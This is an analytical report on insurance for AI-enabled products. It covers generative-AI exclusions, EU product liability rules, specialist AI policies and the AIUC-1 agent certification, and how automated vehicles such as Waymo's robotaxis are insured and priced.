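Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the number had been zero in mid-2025 and that monthly filings peaked at 413 in February. Every state except Minnesota had at least one.

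These figures show that many insurers want the option of using an exclusion, but an insurer can file one and rarely use it. One company that files two forms in 40 states could also account for 80 records. On the other hand, the figures leave out some exclusions because not all insurers have to file their wording.

In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the endorsements at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND researchers had no adoption data in September either, but inferred that insurers whose policies were silent on AI were still the largest group. The endorsements could have a wide reach, since more than 80% of American property and casualty policies use the Insurance Services Office's forms.

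The evidence doesn't support a prediction by a co-founder of Testudo that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. Testudo sells specialist AI cover, so it stood to gain from the exclusions. Insurers also have a reason to hesitate, because they may lose customers. In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

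### Affirmative wording in the UK

Some British insurers are replacing implied AI cover with affirmative wording across major commercial lines, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* (1 October 2026).

In September, Beazley added explicit AI terms to its cyber policies. They cover allegations that a company's use of AI broke regulations, and earnings lost when the company has to shut down an AI system (Business Quarter, *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures*, 2026). CFC then added affirmative AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026), the latest step in a rollout it had announced in June.

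None of these additions is mainly about physical injury. A factory might be able to claim for lost production after it switches off a faulty robot, but it would still need a liability policy to cover injuries to a worker the robot hit.

Wording that explicitly covers AI can also narrow a policy's cover. Fenwick warns that an endorsement may protect a company only in the situations it lists. For example, a policy that doesn't mention AI might cover an injury caused by a robot's wrong movement. If a clause on "errors in AI-generated text" is added, the insurer could argue that it agreed to cover only text errors. The maker should check that the new clause adds to the old cover instead of replacing it.

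Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and they expect insurance that explicitly covers AI to grow as cyber insurance did. American cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business.

The comparison with cyber insurance is encouraging, but businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when the Insurance Services Office dealt with cyber risk in general liability policies. Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy for contractors from insurers that file their wording with the states. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about the next ten years, but a maker renewing its policy in January needs cover now.

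### What changes under EU product liability law

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 changes what European manufacturers may have to pay for, regardless of what their policies cover. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The 1985 rules continue to apply to products already on the market by then.

Because the directive counts software as a product, an injured person can claim against a software company without proving negligence. If a carmaker builds a supplier's defective pedestrian detector into a car and the car hits someone as a result, that person can sue either company. The supplier may not be insured for such a claim, because many software companies rely on technology errors and omissions policies, which usually exclude bodily injury.

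#### Responsibility after the sale

A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. Under the new directive, it loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these were within its control.

If a carmaker's retrained detector is worse at recognising wheelchairs, the carmaker can't escape liability for a resulting accident by showing that the original version worked. It could also be liable if it learns that the detector misses reflective clothing, can fix this remotely, and doesn't. It generally wouldn't be liable if it supplied the fix and the owner didn't install it.

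Makers therefore remain exposed to claims after the sale. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. An update that counts as a substantial modification starts a new period. The directive also removes the member states' option to cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. Such a cap could have limited a carmaker's liability for a fleet of cars with the same faulty neural network.

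#### When a court presumes a defect

The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but several rules make this easier. Once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or logs. The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

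When a maker has broken a safety rule, the presumption depends on the rule's force and purpose. For a warehouse robot sold after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply, the results might be:

| What the worker can prove | Likely effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| The robot left its defined movement space and hit the worker | The court presumes a defect, because the rule exists to prevent such injuries |
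| The maker's robot didn't keep the required records of its safety decisions | Doubtful, because the rule mainly helps authorities check conformity; missing records may still count against the maker if the court orders disclosure |
| The maker ignored a voluntary standard such as ISO 10218 | No presumption, though the court may consider the standard as evidence |
| The detector was less accurate than the AI Act's "appropriate" level | No breach before the duty applies, which for machines should be by August 2028; hard to prove even then without a number |

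Even if a product complies with every mandatory rule, a court can still find that it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. An insurer therefore can't treat a certificate of conformity as a guarantee against claims.

### What 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits show

Insurers have little evidence for pricing this exposure. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND looked for some in insurers' filings with state regulators, databases of AI incidents, records of federal lawsuits, and state laws. They published their findings in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* on 16 September 2026.

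Hinton reports that 599 of the 713 public incidents in their data (84%) were about misinformation and deepfakes, while 150 of the 249 lawsuits (60%) were about intellectual property or improper training by developers. The risk therefore looks quite different in the incidents than in the lawsuits. According to Sellers (2026) in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, companies that merely use AI barely appear in the data.

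Both counts cover only generative AI, so an accident caused by an ordinary pedestrian detector wouldn't be in either. That leaves at most 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits that could concern physical products, and these also include all the privacy breaches, biased decisions and other harms. RAND lists six root causes, from model error to bad governance, but the published counts don't show how many cases involved a physical injury.

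However, physical products account for a sizable minority of incidents in a broader data set that includes non-generative AI. PPC Land describes a study by the software company Paligo of 1,400 AI incidents, in which vehicles and mobile robots accounted for 15.1% (about 211 incidents) and consumer devices for 9.3% (about 130).

In a Gallagher study that Insurance Journal cites, personal injury claims made up 10.2% of AI lawsuits. That category consisted of matters such as privacy violations and misuse of personal data, so the figure does not measure physical injuries.

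To estimate an expected loss, an insurer also needs to know how many products were in use and how much each accident cost. Two hundred robot incidents would be alarming among 1,000 robots but much less so among ten million. Neither set of figures includes the number in use, so an insurer pricing cover for a particular robot has to find out how that robot performs.

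## How do insurers test an AI system before they cover it?

Some insurers measure an AI system's error rate, some require a certificate, and others mainly ask how the company manages its AI. Insurers now sell several specialist AI policies, but most are for software that gives wrong answers or leads to lawsuits over content. These policies offer little replacement cover to a robot maker that has lost its ordinary cover for injuries.

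### What the specialist policies pay for

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, surveys the market for CSIS, a think tank in Washington. He describes four main sellers:

| Seller | What the policy responds to |
|---|---|
| Munich Re, whose aiSure policy dates from 2018 | An AI system performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate in a defined use |
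| Armilla, backed by Lloyd's insurers | Underperformance, inaccurate or invented outputs, and regulatory violations |
| Testudo, since January 2026 | Lawsuits against medium and large companies over their use of generative AI, if the claim arrives during the policy period |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses from AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, if they hold a certificate under AIUC's own standard |

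Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. According to Allen, specialist AI cover in general has a ceiling of $25 million to $50 million.

The evidence an applicant needs depends on the policy. For aiSure, Munich Re and the applicant have to agree on how to measure performance, and Munich Re evaluated one of the tools it insures, which screens mortgage applications. AIUC requires its own certificate. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a company governs its AI. The answers, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, don't show how often a robot's detector misses a person.

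Insurers find it easier to cover a company that controls its own model. In 2024, AXA XL launched an AI endorsement that covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not users of services such as ChatGPT. A carmaker that buys a pretrained model can't show how the supplier trained it, which is a problem for both its insurance and its safety case.

Armilla AI's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* argues that insurers "underwrite evidence" rather than intention. But of the kinds of evidence above, only a measured error rate gives insurers a fairly direct way to set a price.

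### What a performance warranty should cost

Suppose a factory buys a camera system that uses a neural network to find cracked parts. The system's maker guarantees that it will miss no more than 5% of them. The factory produces 10,000 cracked parts a year, and each one that reaches a customer costs €1,000. An insurer agrees to pay €1,000 for every missed part above the 500 that the guarantee allows. (All these figures are invented.) The insurer's expected payout is

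*N* × *c* × E[max(*p* − *w*, 0)],

where *N* is the number of cracked parts, *c* is the cost of missing one, *p* is the share that the system misses that year, and *w* is the guaranteed limit. If the insurer's uncertainty about *p* roughly follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, then

E[max(*p* − *w*, 0)] = *s* × [φ(*z*) − *z*(1 − Φ(*z*))], with *z* = (*w* − *m*)/*s*.

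Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. The uncertainty comes partly from the test, which used only *n* cracked parts, and partly from luck during the year:

*s*² = *m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *m*(1 − *m*)/*N*.

In a test on 1,000 cracked parts, the system misses 40, or 4%. This gives *s* = 0.65 percentage points, *z* = 1.54 and an expected payout of about €1,700 a year. The insurer would add its costs and a margin. The table shows how the result changes with what the insurer knows.

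| What the insurer knows | Chance of a claim | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| The true miss rate is exactly 4% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| The system missed 4% of 1,000 parts | 6% | €1,700 |
| The system missed 4% of 300 parts | 19% | €12,200 |
| The system missed 4% of 1,000 parts, and there is a 10% chance that drift adds two percentage points | 15% | €11,700 |

If the true rate is 4%, the observed rate over 10,000 parts would almost never exceed 5% by chance. Nearly all of the price therefore comes from uncertainty about the true rate, which a maker can reduce by paying for a larger test.

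Drift is harder to deal with because the test provides no evidence of how likely it is. A 10% chance of drift makes the expected payout almost seven times as large. The insurer has to guess the probability or limit its exposure, for example by requiring new measurements every few months. It should also require a new test after any retraining.

#### One fault in a hundred factories

Suppose the insurer covers 100 factories that use the same network, with the same 10% chance of drift at each. It expects to pay about €1.2 million a year. If drift occurs independently at each factory, it will affect about ten of them in a typical year, and the total payout will rarely exceed €2 million. But if a bad update causes drift at all 100, the insurer will owe about €10 million, more than eight times what it expected.

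The insurer also bases all 100 factories' premiums on the same test. If the 1,000 test parts happened to be easy ones, it has charged every factory too little.

Allen compares this kind of loss to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one faulty software update disabled computers at many companies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers can't afford for one AI provider's mistake to cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses. This risk helps explain why specialist policies have low limits, since a limit is the simplest protection against a fault that nobody can price.

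#### When errors don't cost the same

The calculation is even less suitable for injuries. Each missed crack might cost roughly €1,000, but when a car's system misses a pedestrian, it usually costs nothing, because the driver brakes or the next camera frame is better, while one miss may cost millions. An accuracy test doesn't measure how often misses lead to accidents or how serious those accidents are, and an insurer would need to know both.

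Generative AI has a similar problem. Allen's examples of losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, for false information from an airline's chatbot, to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the lack of historical data the core challenge of insuring AI. A performance test can partly make up for missing data on how often a system is wrong, but not on what its errors cost.

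### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC, a startup in San Francisco, launched its standard for AI agents in 2025. AIUC-1 is voluntary, although AIUC makes certification a condition of its insurance. The January 2026 version has 49 requirements, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. They cover six areas:

| Area | Typical concerns |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaked data, exposed intellectual property and improper use of personal data |
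| Security | Attacks such as prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads |
| Safety | Harmful outputs |
| Reliability | Invented facts and unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | Plans and named people for dealing with failures |
| Society | Harm beyond the agent's users |

All seven requirements on data and privacy are mandatory, according to the software company Aguardic. Some of the standard's 49 requirements call for technical controls, while others need only documents and procedures. The audit firm Sensiba says AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so a buyer should check which version a certificate refers to.

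The requirements on "tool calls" are among the most relevant to machines. A tool call is an instruction from an agent to other software, such as an order to send a payment or, in a robot, to move an arm. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the company must prevent tool calls that exceed the agent's authority, and expert third parties must test this at least every three months. The company also needs a plan for outputs that seriously hurt customers, with named people responsible for carrying it out.

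#### Tests, audits and retests

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop the standard, and the security executive Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, certification works roughly like this:

1. AIUC helps the applicant fix gaps in its policies and technical controls.
2. AIUC tests the system with adversarial scenarios, which are deliberate attempts to make it fail.
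3. An auditor that AIUC has accredited collects the other evidence and writes a report.
4. AIUC issues the certificate and repeats the technical tests every quarter. The audit is annual.

The software company Fieldguide (2026) says that certification involves thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests of its own system, including tests for prompt injection and invented answers.

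If a system passed 900 independent tests of one kind without a failure, the zero-failure rule would put its failure rate below about 0.33% with 95% confidence. KPMG's tests covered several kinds of failure, so they provide weaker evidence about each one. Adversarial tests are good at finding weaknesses, but they also aren't a random sample of normal use. An insurer can't use the failure rate from these tests in the warranty calculation, because it doesn't know how often customers will encounter the same situations.

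The quarterly retests are a sensible response to drift, and they are more frequent than most checks that product safety rules require. But if a supplier changes an agent's model the day after a retest, the new version could run for almost three months before AIUC tests it.

ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, was the first company to earn the certificate and became a named AIUC policyholder in February 2026. In August, Lovable became the first certified platform for coding agents. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that the certification comes with underwriting from Lloyd's.

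### Can AIUC judge its own customers?

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites a critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC also helps applicants prepare for its tests. It may pass a weak system to gain a certified customer, much as credit rating agencies before 2008 gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them.

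AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly lose money on claims against certified agents. This distinguishes AIUC from the rating agencies. The strength of the incentive depends on AIUC's share of each loss, and Lovable's arrangement suggests that Lloyd's insurers carry at least part of the risk. The financial incentive also disappears for harm that the policy doesn't cover. If a certified agent injured somebody and the policy excluded injuries, AIUC would lose some of its reputation but wouldn't pay the claim.

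Zeltser identifies two other weaknesses. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a company seeking certification chooses what to have certified. A robot maker could have its customer-service assistant certified and then advertise the certificate beside the robot. The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that "functionally independent" people should review important AI uses. The board would be right to ask how AIUC's own tests meet that standard. In October 2026, AIUC announced a joint certification with the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems. The AICPA could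 make the auditing more rigorous, but AIUC still has a financial interest in the result.

### Does any of this cover injuries?

Allen's descriptions of the four specialist policies don't mention cover for bodily injury. A robot maker could perhaps use a policy like aiSure to guarantee its detector's accuracy, but the policy would pay because the detector fell short of that accuracy, not because somebody was hurt.

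The maker still has to rely mainly on ordinary liability cover. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight lines of business insurance. It rated only 13 of the 112 combinations as available, including injury and property damage under general and product liability policies. However, the Verisk exclusions for generative AI took effect less than three months later.

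Suppliers' contracts are unlikely to cover the losses that insurance doesn't. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a carmaker pays $200,000 a year for the language model in its voice assistant, and a wrong command causes a $5 million injury. The carmaker could recover at most $200,000 under those terms. OpenAI and several competitors exempt intellectual property claims from their liability limits, but not injury claims.

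One new British policy does cover a physical product. *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (Beinsure, November 2026) reports that the policy covers humanoid robots, including liability and malfunctions. It is for robots in the home, so it doesn't replace the manufacturer's own product liability cover.

#### Do insurers ask for the safety standards?

These accounts contain no evidence that insurers ask for IEC 61508 or ISO/PAS 8800, either in application forms or as a condition of cover. Allen mentions neither. Fieldguide says that AIUC-1 draws on ISO/IEC 42001, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and two catalogues of security threats, none of which is a functional safety standard. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on an OECD site, also recommends governance frameworks to insurers.

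Insurers may still ask for safety evidence in private. An underwriter who covers industrial robots, for example, can request a safety case and might not think of it as an AI requirement. But a maker can't assume that evidence prepared for a safety assessor will lower its premium, or that the assessor will give weight to an AIUC-1 certificate. "Safety" in AIUC-1 mostly concerns what an agent outputs, while someone assessing a robot also needs to know whether it stops in time.

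### Insurers as private regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do some of the work of government safety regulators. Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to find out what causes them. *LawAI Research Notes I*, a memo on compulsory AI insurance, lists three ways insurers can influence their customers: making them bear part of each loss, charging more for higher risks, and supervising them directly.

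The classic precedent is steam boiler insurance, which a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began selling in 1866 along with regular inspections. An inspector could find a corroded plate before it burst, and the owner had a financial reason to repair it. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout gives an older example, the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin helped establish in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. Allen adds that American building owners follow fire codes mainly because they can't get insurance otherwise, and that crash ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety have shaped car design for decades.

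These cases make it plausible that insurance prevents accidents, but they don't measure how many it prevented, because better steel and state boiler laws also made boilers safer. Boilers are also easier to inspect than AI systems. A corroded plate in one boiler doesn't mean that others have the same fault, whereas copies of an AI model share their faults, and an update can change the model after it has been inspected.

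The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a better example to follow for testing learned components. It found that two cars failed to slow for a dummy in reflective strips, and it did not need to see either maker's software to do so. Insurers could run similar tests on warehouse robots and publish the results. A robot maker would then have a reason to fix any problems the tests revealed, even if its own insurer had never asked it to.

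Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They think insurers often lack the ability or the incentive to make their customers safer. For example, if the factory's insurer pays for a test that improves the camera system, a competitor that didn't pay for the test can offer the factory a cheaper policy the following year.

Cyber insurance is the sceptics' strongest evidence. Allen describes a 2025 study in which Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, not on their customers' security. The insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance further attacks. So the business grew but did little to regulate security.

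Abraham is optimistic about AI insurance in his work with Sharkey but sceptical about regulation by insurance in his work with Schwarcz. The two views are compatible because insurers can pay for accidents without preventing them.

Allen replies that cyber insurers failed because they couldn't see inside their customers' systems, didn't pool data on incidents and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check. This explanation seems right, but AI insurers have the same three problems today. Even an AIUC employee who defends insurers in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees with the sceptics that many things would have to go right.

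### What the CSIS paper proposes

Allen makes four proposals for the United States:

1. **An incident database.** NIST would collect anonymous reports, as an American aviation programme does for pilots' near misses. A new law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.
2. **A working group on exclusions.** State and federal officials would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be and map what businesses can't insure. They would also set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI, excludes it or leaves the question open. Lloyd's made its insurers do something similar for cyber risk from 2019.
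3. **A government backstop for catastrophes.** Companies would bear the first losses, an industry fund the next, and the government only what remained. A July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and AI researchers suggested about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions for the second.
4. **Licensed verifiers.** Independent verification organisations would check AI systems against measurable standards, and passing would bring legal benefits.

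The second proposal could help robot makers soonest because it needs no new law. Allen suggests the group could recommend keeping bodily injury out of the exclusions. It might also settle whether a pedestrian detector is "generative", which would avoid litigation over the question.

The database would help less than Allen suggests unless it also recorded how many products were in use. The backstop might not cover most products, because Allen would limit it to failures of widely used general-purpose models. For example, a fault in one carmaker's own detector could injure people across a fleet without qualifying for the backstop.

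The fourth proposal has advanced furthest. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows the state to license up to five verifiers from July 2027. Companies can choose whether to take part, and courts will give verification a defined weight as evidence. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, would create a presumption that a company isn't liable for the kind of harm its verifier checked for. The presumptions in the new European directive, by contrast, all favour the injured person.

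Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of these verifiers, funded Allen's paper. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects that developers would choose and pay the organisations that judge them. He would require liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk has money at stake. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, by Oxford researchers, also proposes compulsory insurance for some uses of AI.

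Allen answers that the state would license the verifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio texts forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check or to work for them. These rules would prevent the crudest conflicts, but a verifier would still want the robot maker it checks to hire it again. Weil's plan deals with that problem better, but it works only if insurers will sell the cover, and more than 60 American insurance groups have filed for the right to exclude AI.

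## How are automated vehicles and robots insured?

Insurers know more about automated vehicles than about any other learning-enabled system. Most countries require vehicle owners to buy liability cover, drivers make many claims, and cars record their mileage, so insurers can compare claims per million miles for software and human drivers. The comparison looks very favourable for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, but the data come from a few American cities and can't show what a rare serious accident will cost. Robots have no comparable record, though insurers have begun to sell cover for them.

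### Who pays the injured person?

If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, a dispute over whether its detector was defective could take years. Legislators have chosen different ways to make sure that somebody can pay:

| Place | Who pays | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | The vehicle's insurer, if the car caused the accident while driving itself | Unlimited cover for injuries; at least £1.2 million for property |
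| Germany | The insurer of the vehicle's keeper, who is liable without fault | Liability of up to €10 million for injuries and €2 million for property; compulsory cover of at least €7.5 million and €1.3 million |
| California | The company, its insurer or its guarantor, once a court finds the company liable | $5 million in insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance |

All these rules are binding. Under the British rule, which comes from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an injured pedestrian does not have to prove a defect. The insurer pays and may then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. If the owner failed to install an update that was clearly critical to safety, the policy can exclude the owner's own injuries, but the insurer must still pay the pedestrian.

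The Act applies only when nobody needs to monitor the car. According to the law firm Weightmans, the first automated vehicles due on British roads in spring 2026 would have a supervising driver, so their accidents would fall under ordinary motor law. As of 2025, the government aimed to bring the fuller Automated Vehicles Act 2024 into effect in the second half of 2027.

German law makes a vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, liable even if nobody made a mistake, and doubles the usual liability limits when an automated driving function causes the accident. The keeper's insurer can afterwards claim against the maker. The new EU product liability directive should make this easier for newer products, because an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's rights, including the presumptions of defect, which British insurers can't rely on.

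PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that 38 American states have rules on liability cover for automated vehicles, with minimums from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. California's minimum is the same whether a company has ten cars or a thousand. The state requires a company to prove in advance that it can pay, for example with a surety bond, which is a financial firm's promise to pay if the company doesn't.

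Allianz Partners will supply Waymo with both fleet and product liability insurance for its launches in London and Munich, according to PYMNTS. Having one insurer for both could prevent some disputes, because if Allianz Partners tried to recover a fleet insurance payout from Waymo, it would be claiming against its own product liability policy.

### Claims per million miles

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies of third-party liability claims. The first compared Waymo's cars with a benchmark for human drivers, which was based on more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles and adjusted for the postal areas where Waymo drove. Carrier Management (2023) reports that Waymo's cars drove 3.87 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had no injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims than the benchmark.

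By the zero-failure rule, that distance shows only that the injury claim rate was below about 0.8 per million miles. The human rate in the later study was roughly one per million miles, so the first result was encouraging but not overwhelming.

The second study, published in December 2024, covered 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It found nine property claims and two injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). The intervals below are approximate and assume that the claims were independent and that the human rate is known exactly.

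| Comparison group | Claims | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | Property damage | 88% | 77% to 95% |
| All human-driven vehicles | Injury | 92% | 71% to 99% |
| Newest human-driven vehicles | Property damage | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Newest human-driven vehicles | Injury | 90% | 64% to 99% |

The comparison with newer vehicles is more useful because many of them brake automatically or warn the driver. Even at the cautious end of the intervals, Waymo had far fewer claims. But two more injury claims would have lowered the 92% reduction to about 84%, and people can file such claims years after an accident.

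In the first study, trained people driving Waymo's cars by hand had 45% fewer injury claims and 34% fewer property claims than ordinary drivers. Part of the advantage may therefore come from using well-maintained cars and sober, careful drivers. A city deciding whether to replace professional taxi drivers should probably expect a smaller improvement than the 92%.

### Later studies count crashes

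The newer evidence covers more miles but counts crashes instead of claims. Waymo (2024) explains that its crash figures include collisions regardless of who was at fault, while liability claims help to show who was responsible. An insurer is interested in both, since a car that other drivers often hit may be expensive to repair even if it is not at fault.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, compared Waymo with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report many trivial contacts that a motorist would never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. Only 22% of the crashes in their sample, which included other companies' vehicles, definitely or possibly met this standard.

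Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. This makes sense because good software can prevent the first kind of crash much more easily than the second.

The judgements about police reports were subjective, though two of the three researchers had to agree on each one or discuss it until they did. Teoh and colleagues consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow because somebody has to read every report.

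Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. It had about three crashes of the second kind, where human drivers would have had about 58.

### What the mileage can't show

These results apply only to the places and roads where Waymo drove. Its cars almost never drove on freeways during the periods that Swiss Re and IIHS studied, and Waymo's own human benchmark still excludes freeway driving. In November 2026 Waymo suspended freeway driving after California regulators imposed new restrictions (Carlson and Lung, 2026, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*). An insurer asked to cover freeway trips can't assume that they will be as safe as trips on city streets.

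They also apply only to Waymo, which is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't calculate its competitors' crash rates, and a competitor with a worse record has an obvious reason not to publish its mileage. Waymo's own mileage is self-reported.

Deaths remain too rare for a useful comparison with human drivers. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. If an operator had one or two over the same distance, the difference could easily be due to chance.

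Some costly accidents may be missing from the comparison. Waymo's data leave out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. If a cyclist swerves around a badly parked robotaxi and another car hits them, the robotaxi's insurer may still receive a claim. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Developing News* describes a lawsuit over a serious injury involving two Waymo taxis that blocked a bike lane.

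### Pricing the next city

When Waymo opens in a new city, its insurer needs a price before any local claims exist. Jang starts from credibility theory, which insurers have used for decades to combine a customer's own record with the average:

estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate.

The weight *Z* is between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of data. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026, an average of 5.59 crashes per million miles. Phoenix had a rate of 2.90 and a *Z* of 0.455, so its estimate was 4.37. Austin had the highest rate, 10.15, but it had so few miles that its *Z* was only 0.115 and its estimate fell to 6.12, close to the average.

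The usual method assumes that risk changes slowly, as it does for a population of human drivers, but any software release can change the risk suddenly. Waymo's crashes in this period involved three software versions. Jang therefore estimates a separate effect for each version, and bases the estimate for a new city mostly on data from cities with similar streets. The estimate for Boston, for example, relies mainly on data from San Francisco.

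| New city | Predicted crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |

The intervals rightly show great uncertainty, since the top of Miami's is about 250 times the bottom. But the predictions look much too low. San Francisco had 6.98 crashes per million miles, nearly six times the prediction for Boston, and no city where the vehicles already operate had fewer than 2.9. The predictions seem to assume a software version of average risk. Jang's model estimates that the version involved in most of the crashes has about six times that risk, which would explain the gap. An insurer that based its premiums on the median prediction could lose a lot of money.

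Jang also calculates that it would take about twelve cities to show reliably whether borrowing from similar cities works better than a simpler measure of similarity. The method is a sensible way to organise the problem, but four cities aren't enough to prove it. The method predicts reported crashes, which are far more common than liability claims, so an insurer would still have to estimate how many crashes lead to a claim and what each claim costs.

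### Half price when the software drives

Some insurers already charge different prices for human and automated miles. According to PYMNTS, the American insurer Lemonade roughly halves its per-mile price for Tesla owners while the Full Self-Driving software is on. Suppose a driver normally pays 10 cents a mile and drives 1,000 miles a month. If the software drives 600 of them, the bill falls from $100 to $70. (These amounts are invented.)

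Tesla's system is Level 2, so the driver has to supervise it and can still be liable. The discount therefore reflects the combined performance of the driver and the neural network. It might also partly reflect easier conditions, because drivers may switch the system on in light traffic and off when driving gets difficult. This isn't necessarily a problem for the insurer as long as drivers keep doing it. But halving the price per mile gives them a reason to leave the system on in heavy rain, and if they do, the old data would understate the risk.

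Other insurers are more cautious. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, an association of American mutual insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers set different rates for automated miles. Repair costs matter because a light bump that scratches an ordinary car may destroy an expensive sensor on a robotaxi.

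#### Who was driving?

An insurer can charge by driving mode only if it can find out which mode the car was in. If the driver grabs the wheel one second before a crash, the record may show a human in control, though the software created the danger. The Association of British Insurers has asked for data from 30 seconds before an accident to 15 seconds after it. German law requires cars with automated driving functions to record the time and place of each handover between driver and system, each request for the driver to take over, and each technical fault. An injured person can obtain these records if they need them for a claim.

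Such records can establish who was driving, but they don't show why the car failed to stop. A British insurer trying to recover what it paid from the manufacturer would also want the camera images.

#### What the car must be able to do

Thatcham Research, a vehicle research centre funded by British insurers, has published criteria with the Association of British Insurers for cars that drive themselves. For example, a car should:

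- work only in the conditions for which its maker designed it
- make clear whether the driver or the car is in control
- stop safely if the driver doesn't take over
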